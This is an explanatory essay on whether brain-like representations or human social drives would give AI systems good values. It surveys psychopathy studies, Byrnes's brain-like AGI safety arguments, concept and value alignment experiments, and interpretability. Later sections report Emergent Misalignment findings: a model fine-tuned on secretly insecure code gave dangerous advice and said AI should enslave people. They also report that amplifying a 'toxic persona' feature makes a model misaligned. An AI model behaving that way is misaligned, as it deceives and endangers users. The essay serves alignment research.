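Some people understand what others value and harm them anyway. A fraudster who targets pensioners needs a good idea of what they hope for and fear. Psychologists have studied this in people with psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and people with no criminal record. The three groups gave similar judgements. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found only a small relationship between psychopathy and moral judgement. Answers to imaginary dilemmas show only what people say, but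 they suggest that most of the difference in conduct doesn't come from failing to recognise a wrong.

Researchers have also looked for brain differences in people with psychopathy. Yang and colleagues (2009) reported that the amygdala, which helps people learn what is threatening, was 17 to 19 per cent smaller on average in 27 people with psychopathy than in 32 others. Motzkin and colleagues (2011) found weaker connections between the amygdala and a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in weighing choices. These samples are small, and the evidence is less consistent than it looks. Jalava and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, found that reviews of structural brain scans mention negative results much less often than the original studies report them. Some differences also depend on the task. When Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed offenders with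 psychopathy films of hands touching or hurting each other, the offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the gap shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise.

If these differences lie in particular circuits, a brain-like network that copied typical versions of those circuits might care about others as most people do. But researchers have not identified the circuits with any confidence, and the usual benchmarks don't cover them. A network could presumably match the visual cortex of a person with psychopathy as well as anyone else's. And if the differences are small, they would hardly change a score averaged over many parts of the brain.

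### Human-like learning without human drives

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which is the source of innate drives. This division suggests how the same gap could arise in a machine. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in similar ways, but the steering subsystem rewards burying nuts in the squirrel and things like winning other people's approval in the person. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this picture a "remarkable synthesis". Its author had independently proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

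*Two subsystems*, a chapter of Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It sorts the drives that such a system might have into three groups:

| Drives | Example | Would a brain-like AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Those needed for general intelligence | Curiosity | Yes, at least early in training |
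| Other human drives | Kindness to friends | Only if someone works out how they operate and installs them |
| Anything else a programmer might choose | Predicting stock prices | If the programmer chooses them |

Byrnes concludes that unless people work to prevent it, brain-like AGI will by default have radically non-human and dangerous motives. The argument depends on the claim that intelligence does not require kindness or similar drives. Byrnes's main evidence is that some people with very unusual social drives still master language, science and long-term planning. They can also explain what justice requires, even though it does not motivate them.

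That evidence shows that social drives can vary a great deal, but not that a mind could become intelligent without any. Byrnes accepts that even people with psychopathy have some social drives, and suspects that an AGI might need a built-in tendency to attend to human faces or speech. But attending to people doesn't require wishing them well, so the conclusion still holds.

Byrnes is more hopeful about reproducing the drives deliberately. *Two paths forward*, a later chapter, explains that humans are at least evidence that social drives can lead to moral behaviour, whereas nothing in nature shows that people can directly control what an AGI wants. The drives also seem partly separable. Byrnes thinks one circuit underlies compassion for friends and another underlies pleasure in a rival's misfortune, so engineers might strengthen the first and weaken the second. They might not need to reproduce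 every detail if a fifth of the circuitry accounts for most human social behaviour.

Raising an AI like a child would not make up for a lack of human-like social drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and some of these animals later mauled someone. But a person's values also depend on experience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes someone who takes pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. The pride might come from loving the films, or from wanting to be like older children who admire the princesses. Engineers who gave an AI social drives would have to predict what values those drives would produce in a life quite unlike a human childhood.

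This is why Byrnes does not treat an AGI's resemblance to people as an easy argument for its safety. If an AGI were like people in every respect, researchers could predict its behaviour by observing people. But it is unlikely to have a human body or grow up in a human community, its copy of human drives would probably be incomplete, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. The designers of a system that differs from people in such ways need to understand how drives and experience produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says the textbook on that subject has yet to be written.

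The argument applies less directly to language models, which first learn by imitating human text. A model can learn how people talk about fairness, and often the behaviour that goes with it, without having human drives. Those values may or may not persist under further training.

### Concepts as a precondition

A system without the concept of a promise can't value keeping promises. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that, for reasons like this, people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

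*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, shows how an observer who gets a person's concepts wrong can also misjudge her values. In its example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building that she mistakenly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

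The standard method for inferring what someone wants from their actions is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It looks for the rewards that would best explain the actions, usually on the assumption that the person understands the situation correctly. Rane and colleagues infer the person's understanding at the same time:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

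Here $\zeta$ is the observed behaviour, $R$ is what the person finds rewarding, and $\tilde{T}$ is how the person thinks the world works.

Suppose an observer initially thinks that Alice is equally likely to prefer the restaurant or the bakery, and equally likely to know or not know about the shortcut to the bakery. If she always goes to the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach, one trip to the restaurant rules out only the case in which she prefers the bakery and knows the shortcut. The chance that she prefers the bakery falls from a half to a third. An observer who assumes that she knows the shortcut puts that chance at zero. If she later passes a bakery with a door on the street and goes in, the first observer can infer that she preferred the bakery all along but didn't know about the shortcut, while the second has to treat one of the trips as an error.

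The researchers tested this with simulated people in three small mazes. Some didn't notice the shortcuts in two of the mazes, so they could reach their preferred goal only in the third. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 human participants watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to those of the joint method.

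Misunderstanding someone's concepts can be very costly in theory. The paper gives an upper limit on how much worse the standard method can do:

$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

The last term measures how much the person's picture of the world differs from the real world, $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward at stake, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ rises from 2 to 90. Errors about concepts could therefore matter most for systems that plan far ahead.

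All this supports the claim that a helper needs to grasp a person's concepts, but it doesn't show that a system with that grasp will try to help. The restaurant's owner could make the same inference about Alice and then lock the building so that she never finds the bakery.

Acceptable values require certain concepts, so learning that an AI system has those concepts is some evidence that its values are acceptable. If 400 of 1,000 possible systems have the concepts, and 20 of those 400 also have acceptable values, then learning that a system has the concepts raises the chance that its values are acceptable from 2 to 5 per cent. But if 990 of the systems have the concepts and the same 20 have acceptable values, the chance stays at about 2 per cent. Current language models are probably closer to the second case, since nearly all of them can tell a gift from a bribe.

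Shared values may also require a looser match between representations than similarity scores measure. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* bases value alignment on the alignment of representations, which it describes as "processability, not agreement". This requires translations between different ways of representing the world, and a measure of what each translation loses. The paper favors keeping the differences because people who see a situation differently notice different errors. For example, one person might see a safety risk in a new policy and another a threat to civil rights. A system with a low RSA score could meet this standard if someone could translate its representations.

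### Learning values from feedback

Wynn and colleagues tested whether human-like representations help a system learn values when someone teaches it. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or resting from exercise after a hard month. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people rating each quality.

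A simple learning program then repeatedly chose among ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. It used one of 20 language models to judge how similar the actions were, and these similarity judgments stayed fixed. The program practised on 25 actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The program generalised from known actions to new ones by similarity. In the version that the paper analyses mathematically, the predicted ratings are

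$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings of the known actions, $K$ their similarities to one another, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new actions. With a single known action, the prediction is its rating multiplied by the similarity. Suppose a person rates stealing candy 40 points below neutral. A program that considers stealing a quarter 0.9 as similar predicts 36 points below neutral and avoids it. One that puts the similarity at 0.2 predicts only 8 points below.

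Programs that used more human-like similarities usually chose better among the new actions. The table shows the correlations of human-likeness with average reward and with the number of bad choices (actions rated below 50 on the quality in question).

| Quality | Correlation with reward | Correlation with bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 |
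| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The result for difficulty was not statistically significant, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced people's similarity judgements with similarity in the length of the descriptions. After practising on morality, the program that used people's judgements made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 rounds with new actions, compared with 438 for the program that used length.

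This is the strongest evidence that representational alignment can help with value alignment, but it is limited. Only 20 language models were tested, so the correlations are less certain than the 100 runs per model might suggest. During practice on morality, programs with more human-like similarities earned more reward but made slightly more bad choices. According to the paper, this is because they took more actions just below the cut-off and fewer seriously bad ones. People may also have judged two actions similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case the similarities already contained some of the values the programs had to learn.

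However, the teacher's ratings determine which values the program learns. If a thief rates stealing candy 40 points above neutral, the program with human-like similarities predicts that stealing a quarter is 36 points above neutral. Reversing every rating in the formula reverses every prediction, so human-like similarities would help the program learn the opposite values just as efficiently. As a milder example, the similarities that helped with honesty in the experiment also helped with popularity and social status, which people often pursue dishonestly.

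The ratings were also averages across English-speaking internet users in the United States. If half of them rate an action 20 and half rate it 80, the program learns 50, a rating none of them gave. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on the subject and found that most also relied heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in for values.

The effect was much weaker in nine chat models that received the choices and past rewards as text. Their human-likeness correlated at 0.1 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training on human preferences and moral reasoning. If so, training aimed at behaviour had already produced most of the improvement that human-like representations might have brought.

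### What further training changes

Developers regularly retrain language models to behave differently, so we can check whether brain scores and values change together. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) compared 8 language models with 17 versions that had received instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses. They calculated brain scores using fMRI recordings of people reading or listening to text. Instruction tuning raised the average score by 6.2 per cent. For one model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 0.220 to 0.229.

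Part of the increase came from more training text. When the researchers removed the instructions from the training examples, the score still rose, though by less. Brain scores also correlated with model size (0.95) and general knowledge (0.81). Tuning did not generally make the models better at predicting which words people read slowly. Hadidi and colleagues found that simple features and random splits explained much of the earlier brain scores on two of the three datasets, so the increase needs checking with whole passages or stories held out.

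The study did not measure values. Instruction tuning can make a model more considerate, but the ability to follow instructions helps any user, whatever their aims. Unless the model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, it will write better phishing emails for fraudsters as well as better cover letters for job applicants.

Other experiments have changed a model's values without measuring its brain score. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned in this way. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security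 class.

The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference came from what it implied about the assistant's intentions. Training on a few thousand examples probably did not remove most of what the model knew about people. It is plausible, though not established, that human-like concepts even helped the bad behaviour spread. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a program that groups thefts together learns from one reprimand to avoid them all. A model that groups secretly insecure code with other ways of betraying someone's trust might similarly learn from one kind of betrayal to commit the others.

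Aw and colleagues measured only brain scores and Betley and colleagues only behaviour, but the two kinds of experiment would be easy to combine. Researchers could give the original and misaligned models the same stories, compare each model's activity with brain recordings from the same people, and include a version of the original trained on secure code as a control. If the brain score hardly changed while the answers became hostile, the score would be useless as a test of values. If it fell, the researchers would need to check whether the model had just become worse at language.

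A model's internal activity can still carry information about values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training a model on one value affects its adherence to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and trained four language models on 49 of them, one value at a time. One training method had the model imitate suitable responses, and the other had it prefer the better of two responses.

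They then tested every trained model in situations where two values recommend different actions. If $a$ is how often the original model acts on a value and $a'$ is how often the trained model does, the effect of training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model chooses honesty in 60 per cent of conflicts. If training on some other value raises that rate to 80 per cent, $G$ is 0.5, because half of the remaining gap to 100 per cent has closed. If the rate falls to 30 per cent, $G$ is −0.5.

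To predict these effects before training, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of representing a value. One used the text of the value's description. Another recorded the model's activity for responses that support the value and for responses that oppose it, and took the average difference. Similarity between descriptions barely predicted the effects of training, with a correlation of 0.05. The best activity-based methods reached 0.45. The similarities between values were also consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

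A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, but it's a useful start for developers, who need to anticipate side effects because well-intended training can make a model worse. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and error-prone, and another in which training on specific positive traits improved behaviour broadly.

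The successful predictions came from a model's own activity as it applied a value, and the researchers confirmed them by retraining the model and observing its behavior. Neither step relied on resemblance to people. Agreement between models about how values relate also doesn't mean that they pursue the same values. The method assumes that a model can represent both support for a value and opposition to it, since it subtracts the activity for opposing responses from the activity for supporting ones. Reversing the resulting direction gives a representation of acting against the value.

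### Understanding a system with bad aims

Making a system interpretable doesn't give it good values either. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked the files on many computers, including some in British hospitals, and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. Programmers can follow such software instruction by instruction, but understanding it doesn't change its purpose, which is extortion.

Studying the worm helped people fight it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address. This turned out to stop the worm from spreading, because it was programmed to shut down if the address responded, but it did not unlock the computers that were already locked.

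Something similar is possible with language models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. They found a feature associated with toxic characters that helped predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. But increasing the feature's activity made a normal model misaligned, so someone who wanted a harmful model could use the same discovery.

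Byrnes hopes interpretability will provide extra evidence of safety, but doubts it would be enough, even combined with tests in a closed environment. A summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles. A system that keeps learning may no longer have the aims that an inspector found last month. A company that finds a bad aim must still decide whether to delay its product while a rival releases its own.
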